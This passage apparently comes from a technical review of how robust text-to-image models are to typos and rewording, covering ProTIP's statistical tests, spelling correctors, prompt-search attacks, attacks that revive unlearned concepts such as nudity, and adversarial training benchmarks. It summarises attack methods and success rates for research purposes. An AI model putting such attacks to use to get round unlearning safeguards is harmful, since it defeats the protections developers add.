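1. Generate 1,000 typos, where ProTIP itself usually needs about 50 to 350.
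2. For each typo, keep generating pictures until the distribution of their CLIP scores stops changing shape. Then compare it with the scores for the original prompt, using a t-test if the scores follow a normal distribution and a u-test if they don't.
3. Take the share of harmless typos and attach the margin from the ordinary Hoeffding inequality, which is 0.043 for 1,000 typos at 95% confidence.

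The result is a reference value, not the true value, and it measures something slightly different from ProTIP. With more pictures per typo, the test detects smaller changes, so the reference value should be somewhat lower than the share ProTIP would find with unlimited typos. Close agreement between the two would therefore be partly a coincidence.

### Single prompts against the 0.8 target

For one prompt with a 10% typo rate, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached the target of 0.8 after 70 to 100 typos, depending on which of three confidence levels applied. That count also seems to depend on the use of base-10 logarithms in the margin. At a 20% rate it missed the target, and the reference value was also below 0.8. At both rates, ProTIP's lower bound started far below the reference value and rose towards it as the margin shrank.

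Zhang and colleagues then checked the bound on 107 random prompts in each of two settings. Their measure is the relative looseness of the bound,

|G − L| / G,

where G is the reference value and L is ProTIP's result. If G is 0.80 and L is 0.68, the looseness is 15%. They plot its mean and standard deviation and report that it converges to the margin that the theorem allows. This is reassuring about the bound, but it says nothing about how robust the model is. A prompt with a reference value of 0.50 and a bound of 0.425 also has a looseness of 15%.

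The most detailed results are for a single prompt, tested with 400 typos. With version 1.5 and a 10% typo rate, ProTIP classified 347 of them as harmless and 53 as harmful. The harmless share, 0.87, is comfortably above the target, but subtracting the adaptive margin at 95% confidence leaves 0.75, which is too low to pass. The prompt could have passed earlier if an unusually high share of the first typos had been harmless. Otherwise, at a share of 0.87, a pass would take about 1,300 typos. The exact binomial bound for a fixed sample of 400 is about 0.84, so the data easily support the target, and the prompt does not pass at 400 typos only because ProTIP's margin is wide.

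Some of the 53 typos that the test flagged as harmful may be harmless. The test allows false alarms on up to 5% of harmless typos, which could account for 17 or 18 of the 53.

### Averages over 36 prompts

Zhang and colleagues also report, for 36 random prompts, how many typos the test settled at each of its first four looks. An earlier version of the paper gives the same results as percentages, which imply 400 typos per prompt. Adding up the counts from these looks gives the first three columns of numbers below. The published averages don't show how the remaining typos were classified at the fifth look, so the average score can only be given as a range, from a low that treats them all as harmful to a high that treats them all as harmless.

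| Model and typo rate | Harmless before the last look | Harmful before the last look | Left for the last look | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 10% | 266 | 103 | 31 | 0.67–0.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 20% | 206 | 163 | 31 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 10% | 254 | 108 | 38 | 0.64–0.73 |
| SDXL-Turbo, 10% | 262 | 112 | 26 | 0.66–0.72 |

None of the three models reaches 0.8 on average, even before subtracting a margin, so the prompt with 347 harmless typos makes them look more robust than they usually are. ProTIP cleared 246 of that prompt's typos at the first look, compared with an average of 121 and a standard deviation of 70 between prompts. With so much variation, some prompts must be far more robust than others, but the averages don't show how many would pass.

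Doubling the typo rate lowered scores by roughly the amount expected if two typos in a prompt acted independently. Under that assumption, a score of 0.67 to 0.74 would fall to between 0.44 and 0.55, and the measured range is a little higher. Differences between prompts could explain this, because a prompt that tolerates one typo well probably tolerates two.

The evidence that Stable Diffusion 1.5 is more robust than 1.4 is weak. The earlier version of the paper calls the difference evident, but bases this on one prompt. Over 36 prompts, the test found an average of 108 harmful typos for 1.4 and 103 for 1.5 before the final analysis, and the two ranges in the table overlap almost completely. A large difference would have been surprising, because both models use the same CLIP text encoder, which is the first component a typo affects.

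SDXL-Turbo has two CLIP encoders and is a much larger model, yet its average is about the same. The comparison may be slightly unfair to it, because ProTIP measures a drop in the CLIP score in standard deviations, so the same drop counts for more in a model whose pictures vary less. If a typo lowers the score by 0.8 points, that is 0.4 standard deviations for a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, but 0.8 for one whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. Distilled models like SDXL-Turbo tend to produce less varied pictures, which may be why the test found more harmful typos for it at the first look (64, compared with 47 for version 1.5). Checking this would require the drops in points as well as the verdicts.

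### How many pictures a verdict takes

Most tests ended early, before the last look. For the prompt with 347 harmless typos, 97% of the harmless verdicts and 68% of the harmful ones came early. A verdict at the first look needs a fifth as many pictures as a full test.

The 97% is close to the design's prediction that 98% of tests on typos with no effect should finish by the fourth look. The 68% is low. If harmful typos lowered the scores by half a standard deviation, about 92% of the detections should come before the last look, according to the figures in *Probabilistic Robustness Verification on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. This suggests that many of the harmful typos for this prompt had smaller effects, and that the test probably missed others like them.

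The 246 harmless verdicts at the first look are harder to explain, because even if no typo had any effect, the published boundaries would clear only about 44% of typos at that point, or 177 of 400. If the tests were independent, chance alone could hardly produce 246. Perhaps every typo was compared with the same pictures from the original prompt, and those pictures happened to score slightly low. A shortfall of less than one standard error would be enough. Alternatively, the code may have used different stopping boundaries, or typos may raise the CLIP score a little.

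Across 36 prompts, a test of version 1.5 at a 10% typo rate took an average of 2.14 looks, or about 26 pictures from the misspelled prompt instead of the maximum of 60. The other three settings averaged between 24 and 27 pictures. If the tester also generates as many fresh pictures from the original prompt for each typo, the total is about 51. A test with a single look and the same error rates would need 77, so stopping early reduces the number of pictures by about a third.

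| Task for one prompt | Pictures, sharing the originals | Pictures, with fresh originals |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on one typo | 26, plus up to 60 shared | 51 |
| A pass after 78 typos | 2,100 | 4,000 |
| A score from 400 typos | 10,300 | 20,500 |

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments on NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics cards, and the example settings in their code use 50 denoising steps per picture. Assuming two seconds per picture and reusing the original prompt's pictures for every comparison, one card would take a little over an hour to reach a pass after 78 typos and nearly six hours to compute a score from 400 typos. Scoring all 36 prompts this way at one typo rate would take more than eight days on one card.

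The reference values take far more computation. If Zhang and colleagues calculated one for each of the 107 prompts in both settings, even 60 pictures per typo would total 12.8 million pictures, which would take one card almost 300 days at the same speed. They don't say how many pictures they used.

ProTIP also saves work by stopping once a prompt passes. In the published example it stopped after 78 typos, 122 fewer than a fixed sample of 200, saving about 3,100 pictures. But the saving depends on the fixed sample used for comparison, and a fixed sample of 100 typos also led to a pass in this example. The earlier version of the paper reports a different run, which took 225 typos, and compares it with a fixed sample of 400.

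### Ranking three spelling correctors

A user who can't retrain the model can still correct the prompt before the model receives it. Zhang and colleagues tested three free tools for this: Autocorrect and Pyspellchecker, which correct spelling, and Gramformer, which corrects grammar. They added random typos to prompts, passed them through each tool and ran ProTIP on the results. All three tools appeared to help on an example prompt. Autocorrect performed best overall on that prompt and also across 36 random prompts.

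This ranking required estimating a probability, because a single adversarial example doesn't show how many failures a corrector prevents. Suppose the model tolerates 70% of typos without a corrector. A corrector that repairs 90% of the harmful typos raises the score to 0.97, and one that repairs half of them raises it to 0.85. Both will probably still miss some harmful typos. For instance, a tool that only looks words up in a dictionary won't change "rad" to "red", because "rad" is an English word. If "rad" spoils the picture, an adversarial example exists one edit away whether or not either corrector is used.

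This is the most convincing use of ProTIP in the paper, but much of it could be done without generating images. When a corrector restores the original prompt exactly, the output distribution is unchanged, so the strict definition of R_M can be applied as written, without a statistical test. The tester can generate a million typos, count how many the corrector restores, and use that share as a lower bound on R_M. Only the prompts that still differ after correction need images. Running the image test on the restored prompts would only add false alarms.

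The ranking also leaves out the harm a corrector does to prompts without typos. The corrector might change an unusual name or foreign word to a more common one, and ProTIP detects this only when the prompt also contains a typo. Suppose a corrector raises the score from 0.70 to 0.90. If 46% of typed prompts contain an error, as the typing study suggests for the dog prompt, the corrector prevents failures on 9.2% of all prompts. It does more harm than good if it spoils more than 17% of the correctly spelled ones. That seems unlikely for MS-COCO captions, but less so for lists of characters and place names.

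### Weaknesses of the experiments

ProTIP and the reference value both rely on the CLIP score. If the CLIP score misses a change, both will count the typo as harmless, so they will agree. The comparison can therefore show that ProTIP needs fewer typos and pictures, but not that its results match what people see. Asking a few people to judge the pictures for a random sample of typos would have tested this directly, with very little effort compared with running 1,000 typos per prompt.

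The ProTIP experiments left out closed models such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney because the method needs so many pictures that it was more efficient to run everything on local machines. ProTIP doesn't need access to a model's weights, so the obstacle is practical. At an assumed four cents per picture, a score from 400 typos would cost about $410 for one prompt and nearly $15,000 for 36. The omission matters because a commercial service may use a language model to rewrite prompts before generating a picture. If this corrects typos well, the service might be much more robust than its image model.

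The prompts are also a narrow sample. MS-COCO captions are plain English sentences about ordinary scenes, but people also prompt image generators with fragments, lists of styles and artists' names. The typo rules insert and replace letters of the English alphabet. They have no obvious equivalent for Chinese prompts, where a typical slip on a phonetic keyboard produces a different but valid character. Current models such as Qwen-Image receive many Chinese prompts.

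All three models encode text with CLIP, and the newest is three years old. The encoders in later models have seen far more misspelled text and may well tolerate typos better, but we can't tell from the scores in the table. A small experiment on a current model with the same 36 captions and typos would be better evidence than any argument from the older ones.

### Replications and later models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated ProTIP's results or published a ProTIP score for a model newer than SDXL-Turbo. ProTIP was the only study of text-to-image models in the 2025 overview by Zhao, who helped develop ProTIP. The 2026 version of a paper by Wang and colleagues, three of whom also helped develop ProTIP, still cites only ProTIP for such models.

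In other tests of how image models respond to changed prompts, Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for harmful edits to MS-COCO captions, and *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* compares average CLIP scores before and after a change. Neither result can be converted into the share of random typos that do damage.

The closest later work concerns a different kind of failure. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied models that developers had edited so that they would no longer draw a certain concept, such as nudity, an artist's style or a celebrity's face. They wanted an upper bound on the probability that the concept comes back,

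p = Pr( O(g(x, ξ)) = 1 ),

where x is a random text embedding close to that of the concept, ξ is the starting noise, g is the edited model, and O is an ideal judge that returns 1 if the concept is in the picture. From a limited sample, they calculate a bound B such that p ≤ B + ε with confidence 1 − δ, where ε is an allowance for error.

In their procedure, a steering unit searches for a nearby embedding that still carries the concept, and a classifier checks whether the search succeeded. The model generates an image only after this check, and a second classifier then tests the image for the concept. The final bound accounts for both classifiers' error rates, whereas ProTIP does not account for errors in its image test.

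Mansi and colleagues also show why they wanted a bound. The usual measure of unlearning is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that bring the concept back. They attacked three edited versions of SD-Turbo, another distilled model, with budgets of 100 to 10,000 queries. The rate was 0% for all three models at 100 queries, but by 10,000 it had risen to 8%, 60% and 65% and was still climbing. A tester who stopped at 100 would have called all three safe. With random sampling from a fixed distribution, a larger budget makes the estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it.

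Across six unlearning methods, the paper's upper bounds were on average 16.2% higher than the attack success rates. The paper presents this gap as evidence of risks that attacks miss. However, some of the gap is expected, because an upper bound that allows for sampling and classifier errors will usually exceed a simple observed rate.

The work shows that statistical bounds of this kind are practical for image generators, and its yes-or-no judge avoids the need for a set of pictures from every changed prompt. But it can't substitute for a replication of ProTIP. The changes are movements in embedding space that a search has steered towards the concept, and most of them don't correspond to anything a person could type. A low probability of drawing nudity also doesn't show whether the model still draws a recognizable dog when the prompt misspells the word.

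## Searched-for and ordinary prompt changes in other tests

Researchers have tested many more image models than the three that Zhang and colleagues scored with ProTIP. Few of the headline figures from these tests are probabilities, although many look alarming. Attack studies usually count the prompts for which a search found a harmful change, which gives little indication of how common such changes are. Tests that use ordinary prompt changes come closer to measuring a probability, but they often fail to separate the effect of the changed prompt from the normal variation among images generated from the same prompt.

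### Success rates and probabilities

A success rate is the share of prompts for which an attack found at least one harmful change. Suppose two image models receive the same four prompts. Each prompt has ten equally likely typos, and the attacker tries all of them. The table gives invented counts of how many of the ten typos are harmful.

| Prompt | Harmful typos, model D | Harmful typos, model E |
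|---|---|---|
| A white dog with a red ball | 1 | 0 |
| Two cats on a sofa | 1 | 0 |
| A bus in the rain | 1 | 0 |
| A giraffe by a river | 0 | 10 |
| **Attack success rate** | **75%** | **25%** |
| **Average chance that a random typo does harm** | **7.5%** | **25%** |

People who mistype these prompts would get a spoiled result from model E more than three times as often as from model D, even though model D looks three times as vulnerable by its success rate.

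The success rate also depends on how many typos the attacker tries on each prompt. Against model D, the expected success rate is 7.5% when the attacker tries one random typo per prompt, 37.5% when they try five different ones, and 75% when they try all ten. Only the rate from a single random try per prompt estimates the average probability.

A success rate addresses one of the four robustness questions, whether a harmful change exists. It measures the share of prompts for which the search found one. A search can miss a harmful change, so the rate is a lower bound on the share of prompts that have one. This holds only if the changes are judged correctly, which is hard to guarantee when each prompt can produce many different pictures.

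### Searches for harmful wording

*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. Each class had a short prompt, such as "A photo of a bat", and a longer one written by ChatGPT. A program could replace or add words but had to keep the name of the object. It learned over 100 steps which words harmed the pictures, then produced 100 altered prompts per class. An altered prompt succeeded if a CLIP classifier assigned its picture to the wrong class.

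| Prompts | Random changes | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Long | 41.4% | 81.2% |

The column for random changes looks like a probability, but Du and colleagues count success per class. Suppose a class counts as soon as any of its 100 altered prompts works, as their description suggests, and the random changes also had 100 tries. If every class were equally vulnerable, a failure rate of 1.6% per try would be enough to produce the 79.2%, because

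1 − (1 − 0.0156)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.79.

If some classes are more vulnerable than others, the published figure is consistent with an average failure rate anywhere from 1.6% to 79.2% under random changes.

A classifier that mislabels 1.6% of pictures from unaltered prompts would give the same result even if the changes had no effect. The results don't include a success rate for unaltered prompts, so these errors can't be subtracted. But they can't explain everything, because the Inception Score, which is higher when pictures are varied and show recognisable objects, fell from 101 for the original short prompts to 67 for the randomly altered ones.

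Many of the changes also alter the meaning. Adding "and a ball" to "A photo of a bat" turned the animal into a baseball bat, which is a reasonable reading of the new prompt. In another example, a mountain disappeared after "peafowl" replaced "peak". Du and colleagues explain that objects take shape at different speeds during denoising, and that whichever outline forms first can dominate the image. This is a weakness if the user wanted both a mountain and a peafowl, but it doesn't show how the model handles a misspelling of "mountain".

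The success rate also depends on how much the search may change the prompt. Removing the limits on fluency and similarity raised the success rate on long prompts from 81.2% to 91.3%, but lowered the CLIP similarity between the original and altered texts from 0.84 to 0.37. Searching for 150 steps instead of 100 lowered the success rate to 67.2%. The harmful prompts found by the shorter search still existed, so this drop shows only that a search can fail even when harmful prompts exist.

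*Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, also from 2023, searches only among errors that people might make, such as typos and sound-alike spellings, which brings it closer to ordinary use. The test used 100 prompts from each of four collections, and human judges rated roughly 70% to 86% of the attacks successful.

Having people judge the pictures is clearly better than using a classifier that must choose one label. But the result is still not a realistic failure rate, even though the typos are realistic, because a search chooses which ones to use. The same paper also compares the searched-for edits with random ones, and its appendix describes many harmless edits made without a search.

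Zhang and colleagues write in *ProTIP* that earlier studies measured only deterministic robustness, such as the largest loss. This fairly describes the main results of those studies, although both 2023 papers also included random changes for comparison.

The human-judged success rate is lower than ProTIP's results would suggest. ProTIP's averages imply that at least about a quarter of random typos do damage. If that rate were a quarter for every prompt, ten random tries would find a harmful typo 94% of the time, and a search should do better. Prompts differ in how robust they are, which would lower this figure. People may also overlook changes that a statistical test of CLIP scores counts as damage. The two studies used different prompts and different kinds of edit, so this comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

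Harmful prompts are still not hard to find for newer models. *RT2I-Bench* (Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on current image systems, and the most effective ones succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the models. The paper also collects 1,439 altered prompts that lead a wide range of systems to produce mismatched pictures or pictures the attacker chose.

The attacks, prompts and criteria all differ between the 2023 result of 91% and the 2026 result of "over 60%", so the lower figure isn't evidence of progress. The 1,439 prompts are useful for checking whether a new model still has known weaknesses. They can't be used to estimate how often ordinary typos cause trouble, because they were chosen for the benchmark on the basis that they cause failures.

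### Average scores before and after a change

Some tests alter prompts by a fixed procedure and use the altered prompts without selecting among them. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* tested eight image models this way in 2025. The changes included spelling mistakes, emojis, hashtags, capitals with spaces between them, words in another language, irrelevant remarks, broken grammar and obscure vocabulary. The test compared CLIP scores before and after the change.

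| Model | Before | After | Change | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 33.64 | 32.27 | −1.37 | 92.98 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 33.44 | 32.58 | −0.86 | 94.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 32.56 | 31.87 | −0.69 | 93.48 |
| Kolors | 32.62 | 32.18 | −0.44 | 94.77 |
| HunyuanDiT | 33.32 | 33.05 | −0.27 | 94.44 |
| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 32.05 | 32.00 | −0.05 | 94.73 |
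| CogView-3-Plus | 32.77 | 32.86 | +0.09 | 94.34 |
| DALL-E 3 | 32.97 | 33.16 | +0.19 | 94.42 |

(The paper's text says that a higher robustness score means greater sensitivity, but its formula and its discussion of the results imply the opposite.)

The robustness scores are hard to reconcile with the averages next to them. FLUX 1.1 Pro lost only 0.05 points, which should give it a score of 99.8 instead of 94.73. The test probably calculated a score for each prompt and then averaged them, so chance differences in either direction lowered the score. If it used one picture before the change and one after, and pictures of the same prompt had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, a model unaffected by the changes would score about 94.5, which is higher than six of the eight models in the table.

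The change in the average is more informative, because random rises and falls largely cancel out. By that measure, Playground v2.5 lost the most and three models hardly changed. The table has no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

This number is a mean loss, like the q-norm with q = 1, and is not the answer to any of the four robustness questions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's loss of 0.86 points could come from a small drop on every prompt or from a drop of 8.6 points on one prompt in ten. With a threshold for how large a drop counts as a failure, the probability of failure would distinguish between these cases.

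The changes are also harsher than typing errors. Most of the categories have nothing to do with typing. The procedure for spelling mistakes, described in the paper's chapter on language models, uses a program to select the key terms of the text. In the dog prompt, it would presumably misspell "dog" or "ball" rather than "the". This selection favours the words where a typo is most likely to matter, although it doesn't search for harmful changes.

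### Logically equivalent prompts

*MetaLogic* (Shen, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested changes in wording instead of spelling. It used pairs of prompts that should mean the same thing, such as "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat", and generated one picture from each prompt. FLUX.1 dev and DALL-E 3 generated 1,600 pictures in total. The prompts used everyday objects (cats, dogs, cows, apples and bananas) so that unfamiliar words would not cause failures.

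The object detector Florence-2 listed the objects in both pictures. If the lists or the number of objects differed, the pair counted as a mismatch. For prompts that specified positions, the program also compared where the objects were. Shen and colleagues checked samples of ten flagged pairs by hand and found that about 90% were real mismatches. This check did not measure how many mismatches the detector missed.

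FLUX.1 dev had a mismatch rate of 59% and DALL-E 3 one of 71%. The type of rewriting made a large difference.

| Rewriting | What changes | Mismatched pairs | Accuracy that would explain it without any effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | adds a double negative | 52% | 69% |
| Commutative | reverses the order of the objects | 54% | 68% |
| De Morgan | moves the negation | 59% | 64% |
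| Associative | groups the objects differently | 73% | 52% |
| Distributive | repeats an object across two clauses | 86% | 37% |

The last column was calculated for this report and does not appear in the paper. Suppose a model draws the right objects with probability q, whatever the wording, and two wrong pictures never match. Two pictures then match only if both are right, so the mismatch rate is 1 − q². A model that is right 69% of the time would give mismatched pictures for 52% of prompt pairs, even if the two prompts in each pair were identical.

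Errors of this kind are common even when prompts are not reworded. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), the two strongest models on a set of 48 prompts, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, lost points mainly because they drew the wrong number of objects. MetaLogic would classify such an error, for example a third cat in one of two pictures, as a failure to understand logic.

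Shen and colleagues did not measure how often two pictures generated from the same prompt mismatch. Their rates therefore combine sensitivity to wording with ordinary unreliability, much as r-robustness does when it compares single pictures. They could easily have measured the same-prompt mismatch rate and subtracted it. If that rate were 50% for the commutative prompts, reversing the objects would account for only four percentage points of the mismatches they reported.

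Some of the prompts have problems. The De Morgan pairs deny that a picture contains no cat and no dog, so a picture with a cat, a dog or both satisfies them. A perfect model could therefore produce a mismatch by drawing only a cat for one prompt and both animals for the other. As printed, a template for prompts with numbers pairs "a cat and two dogs" with "two cats and a dog", which describe different pictures, although an example elsewhere in the paper is correct. (The counting results are separate from the five rates above.) Few people would type anything like the distributive prompts, which describe the same three objects twice in different orders. Models sometimes responded to such prompts by writing part of the text into the picture.

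The plainest prompts, which joined requests with "and" and gave no positions, provide a more useful figure. With these, only 21% of pairs were mismatched for FLUX.1 dev. Adding "left" and "right" raised the rate to as much as 85%. Here too, part of the increase is probably because the model places objects badly however the request is phrased.

Of the four questions, MetaLogic comes closest to answering the probabilistic one, because its rewordings were not chosen to damage the output. The same design could measure how often a rewording changes the output if it generated several images per prompt and included a control that compares images from identical prompts. The result would still apply only to a fixed list of templates, and any claim about users would need evidence that they phrase requests in these ways.

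### Typos and rewording in 2026

Typos received little attention for a long time. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that work on making image models more robust mostly dealt with prompts containing many objects and neglected small errors, even though users often make them.

*Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) is the most direct recent test. Its 1,140 prompts include versions with typos and synonyms, and the models range from Stable Diffusion XL to Z-Image Turbo and Gemini 3.1 Flash. Fourteen volunteers annotated the pictures. The paper compares prompts with and without typos only on the lettering in the pictures, such as the words on a sign. At most difficulty levels, the lettering was considerably further from the requested text when the prompt contained typos.

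This is only partial evidence that current models are sensitive to typos, because some of the test's prompts ask for a sign with a deliberate misspelling, which the model has to copy exactly. In 30% of cases, the models drew a different misspelling instead. A model that corrected the error would also lose marks, although most people who mistype a prompt would want the correction.

The two abilities differed widely in one annotated example. The prompt asked for a yellow "airplaine" next to two sinks, with a sign reading "Yellow airplane". Z-Image Turbo received full marks for the colour, size and position of the objects, so the typo apparently didn't harm the airplane, but the sign read "Yellow aiplane". We can't generalise about the model from a single picture. The study also used only one random seed throughout, so it can't separate the effect of a typo from that of the starting noise.

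For rewording, there is more data on recent models. TIIF-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, has a short and a long version of each request. "A cup is positioned to the left of a pig" becomes a paragraph in which the pig is "a silent and innocent observer". The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives these overall scores:

| Model | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 71.09 | 71.78 |
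| Qwen-Image | 86.14 | 86.83 |
| GPT Image 1 | 89.15 | 88.29 |

All three averages moved by less than one point, but scores on some groups of prompts changed much more. FLUX.1 dev lost almost seven points on one group and gained nine on another. The long versions also change more than the wording. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque analysed more than 2,000 of the prompts and concluded that over 90% of the pairs they examined gained content in the long version, such as textures or atmosphere. The stable averages are still mildly reassuring, because a model that was easily thrown off by wording should have done worse on the long versions.

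### Stronger encoders and automatic rewriting

Better text encoders may help with typos. Mizutani and colleagues credit the combination of CLIP and T5 with following prompts more closely and drawing text better, though neither is a test of misspelled input. In the 2025 comparison of CLIP scores, Playground v2.5, which uses the same two CLIP encoders as Stable Diffusion XL, had the largest drop, while FLUX 1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3 hardly changed.

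That pattern is weak evidence that the encoders explain the difference. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has T5 as well as CLIP, yet it had the second-largest drop. The eight models also differ in size, training data and other ways, and the published averages combine typos with emojis, hashtags and other changes. The newer models that Spingarn and colleagues used often failed on misspelled prompts, which is some direct evidence that the problem persists. A fair test would be to train the same image model with different encoders and give each version the same typos. As of December 2026, no one appears to have done this.

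Having a language model rewrite prompts automatically is a more promising remedy, and DALL-E 3 normally expands each prompt this way. But Shen and colleagues wanted to test the exact wording, so they began every prompt with an instruction not to add detail. Their 71% result was therefore obtained without one of the DALL-E 3 features most likely to help users.

DALL-E 3's CLIP score rose slightly after the prompt changes in the 2025 comparison, which may be because a rewriter repaired the prompts. The rise could also be due to chance, and CogView-3-Plus's score rose too. Rewriting might even make the pictures less consistent, because a language model can add different details each time. For example, it might set one version of the dog prompt in a park and another in a back garden. Both pictures would suit most users, but MetaLogic's object detector could report a mismatch if only one contained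 a bench.

Where a service lets testers switch off prompt rewriting, they could easily measure its benefit by submitting the same random typos with and without it and comparing how often the pictures are worse than those from the correctly spelled prompt. Published tests of DALL-E 3 cover only parts of this comparison, using different prompts and different measures of failure, so they can't be used to determine how much rewriting reduces the harm from typos.

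## Whether training can raise probabilistic robustness

Training could make the image model itself less sensitive to small changes in its input, whereas a spelling corrector or prompt rewriter leaves the model unchanged. This works for image classifiers, though researchers disagree about which kind of training works best and how much it reduces accuracy. For text-to-image models, researchers have trained text encoders that withstand harmful typos better, but nobody appears to have measured how much this raises R_M.

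### Tall peaks and broad ones

Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks. It shows the network the most damaging version of each training image, together with the correct label:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ γ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, and the average is over the training images. The inner maximum is an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and moves the image back into the norm ball whenever it leaves. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Because the network keeps changing, the attack has to be rerun from scratch each time an image is used.

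Training on random perturbations, which Wang, Webb and Rainforth proposed for probabilistic robustness, drops the attack. Each image receives one random draw of noise, and the network trains on that:

min over θ of E[ L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with δ drawn from Pr.

Zhao argues that training for probabilistic robustness should look for the widest region of failures, which neither method quite does. Suppose the perturbation is a single number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the classifier has two classes. The classifier is wrong when the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. In this example, the loss exceeds that level in two separate regions.

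| Peak | Highest loss | Share of perturbations that fail | R if training removes only this peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and tall | 5 | 2% | 0.75 |
| Broad and low | 1 | 25% | 0.98 |

R starts at 0.73. An attack that searches for the highest loss finds the narrow peak, but removing that peak barely raises R. Removing the broad peak prevents nearly all the failures a user would see under random noise, but the highest loss is still 5.

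Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, turned this idea into a training method, AT-PR. In Zhao's formulation, the inner problem is to find the perturbation δ with the largest k such that every input within distance k of x + δ is misclassified. In the example, k is 0.02 for the narrow peak and 0.25 for the broad one. Nobody can solve this exactly for a real network. AT-PR runs several PGD attacks on each image, estimates how far each resulting adversarial example is from the nearest correctly classified input, and trains on the one that is farthest.

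The picture of two peaks probably exaggerates the difference between the methods. Once ordinary adversarial training has removed the narrow peak, the next attack finds the broad one. PGD also climbs from wherever it starts, so with a random start it should often end up on the broad peak anyway.

In more than one dimension, a wider region of failures can also be less probable than a narrower one. A strip of failures 2 long and 0.1 wide has an area of 0.2, while a disc with a radius of 0.2 has an area of 0.13. AT-PR would choose the disc, because the largest circle that fits in the strip has a radius of 0.05. Images have thousands of dimensions, and their regions of failure may not be round.

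### The PRBench comparison

*PRBench*, first posted in November 2025, is the broadest comparison of these methods. The current version covers 229 image classifiers with ten architectures, from a four-layer network to large vision transformers, on seven datasets (digits, house numbers, small photographs and a 50-class subset of ImageNet). Zhang and colleagues compare ordinary training with six kinds of adversarial training, training on uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise, training that minimizes a tail-risk measure (CVaR), and AT-PR.

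The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. KL-PGD is a variant of adversarial training whose attack pushes the predicted probabilities as far as possible from those for the clean image. Training perturbations were at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The two columns headed R give the average over 100 random perturbations per image, counting only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The last two columns multiply R by the clean accuracy, which is the same as scoring every misclassified image as 0.

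| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | R, noise 0.03 | R, noise 0.1 | All images, 0.03 | All images, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 61.65% | 92.6% | 58.5% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 82.32% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 78.62% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 96.59% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 96.54% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
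| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 97.01% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training, which is meant to defend against attacks, also improves probabilistic robustness, while training on random noise gives almost no protection against attacks. It suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness.

The R columns support this, and Ford and colleagues' formula for flat boundaries may explain why. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, increasing the distance to the boundary from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the error rate from 2.3% to 0.003%. Adversarial training tries to increase that distance directly. Random noise rarely points toward the boundary, so most noisy training images are already easy and the network learns little from them.

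But "for free" is too generous. The network trained with PGD misclassifies 16% of the clean test images, compared with 5% for the ordinary one. The R columns leave out these misclassified images, which are presumably harder, so the remaining sample is easier. *PRBench* defends the omission by citing the rule that a misclassified image has a robustness of 0, but following that rule would mean including those images with a score of 0.

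The ranking changes in the last two columns, which follow the rule. Under noise of the size used in training, the ordinary network beats every adversarially trained network in the table, much as in Robey and colleagues' results. At 0.1, the adversarially trained networks do better than the one trained on uniform noise, but the one trained on Gaussian noise (not in the table) scores highest, at 86.0%.

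Neither way of counting is wrong in itself. ProTIP measures whether the output changes, which is closer to what the R columns measure. Someone choosing a classifier to use in practice needs the last two columns. Scoring all the networks on the images they all classify correctly would also help, because it would compare them on the same images.

Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when the type and strength of the noise aren't known in advance. Under Laplace noise at 0.12, four times the size used in training, the PGD network keeps the right label for 91.3% of noisy copies, compared with 69.4% for the best noise-trained network. When misclassified images count as 0, the figures are 76.5% and 64.8%. However, a developer who expected noise that strong could train on it, and the comparison doesn't include a network trained that way.

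A better starting network can have much of the same effect. A large pre-trained vision transformer with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 has an R of 92.13% at 0.1, compared with 61.65% for ResNet-18. PGD training raises the transformer's R to 98.27% but lowers its clean accuracy from 98.46% to 87.85%, so the share of all noisy images classified correctly falls from 90.7% to 86.3%.

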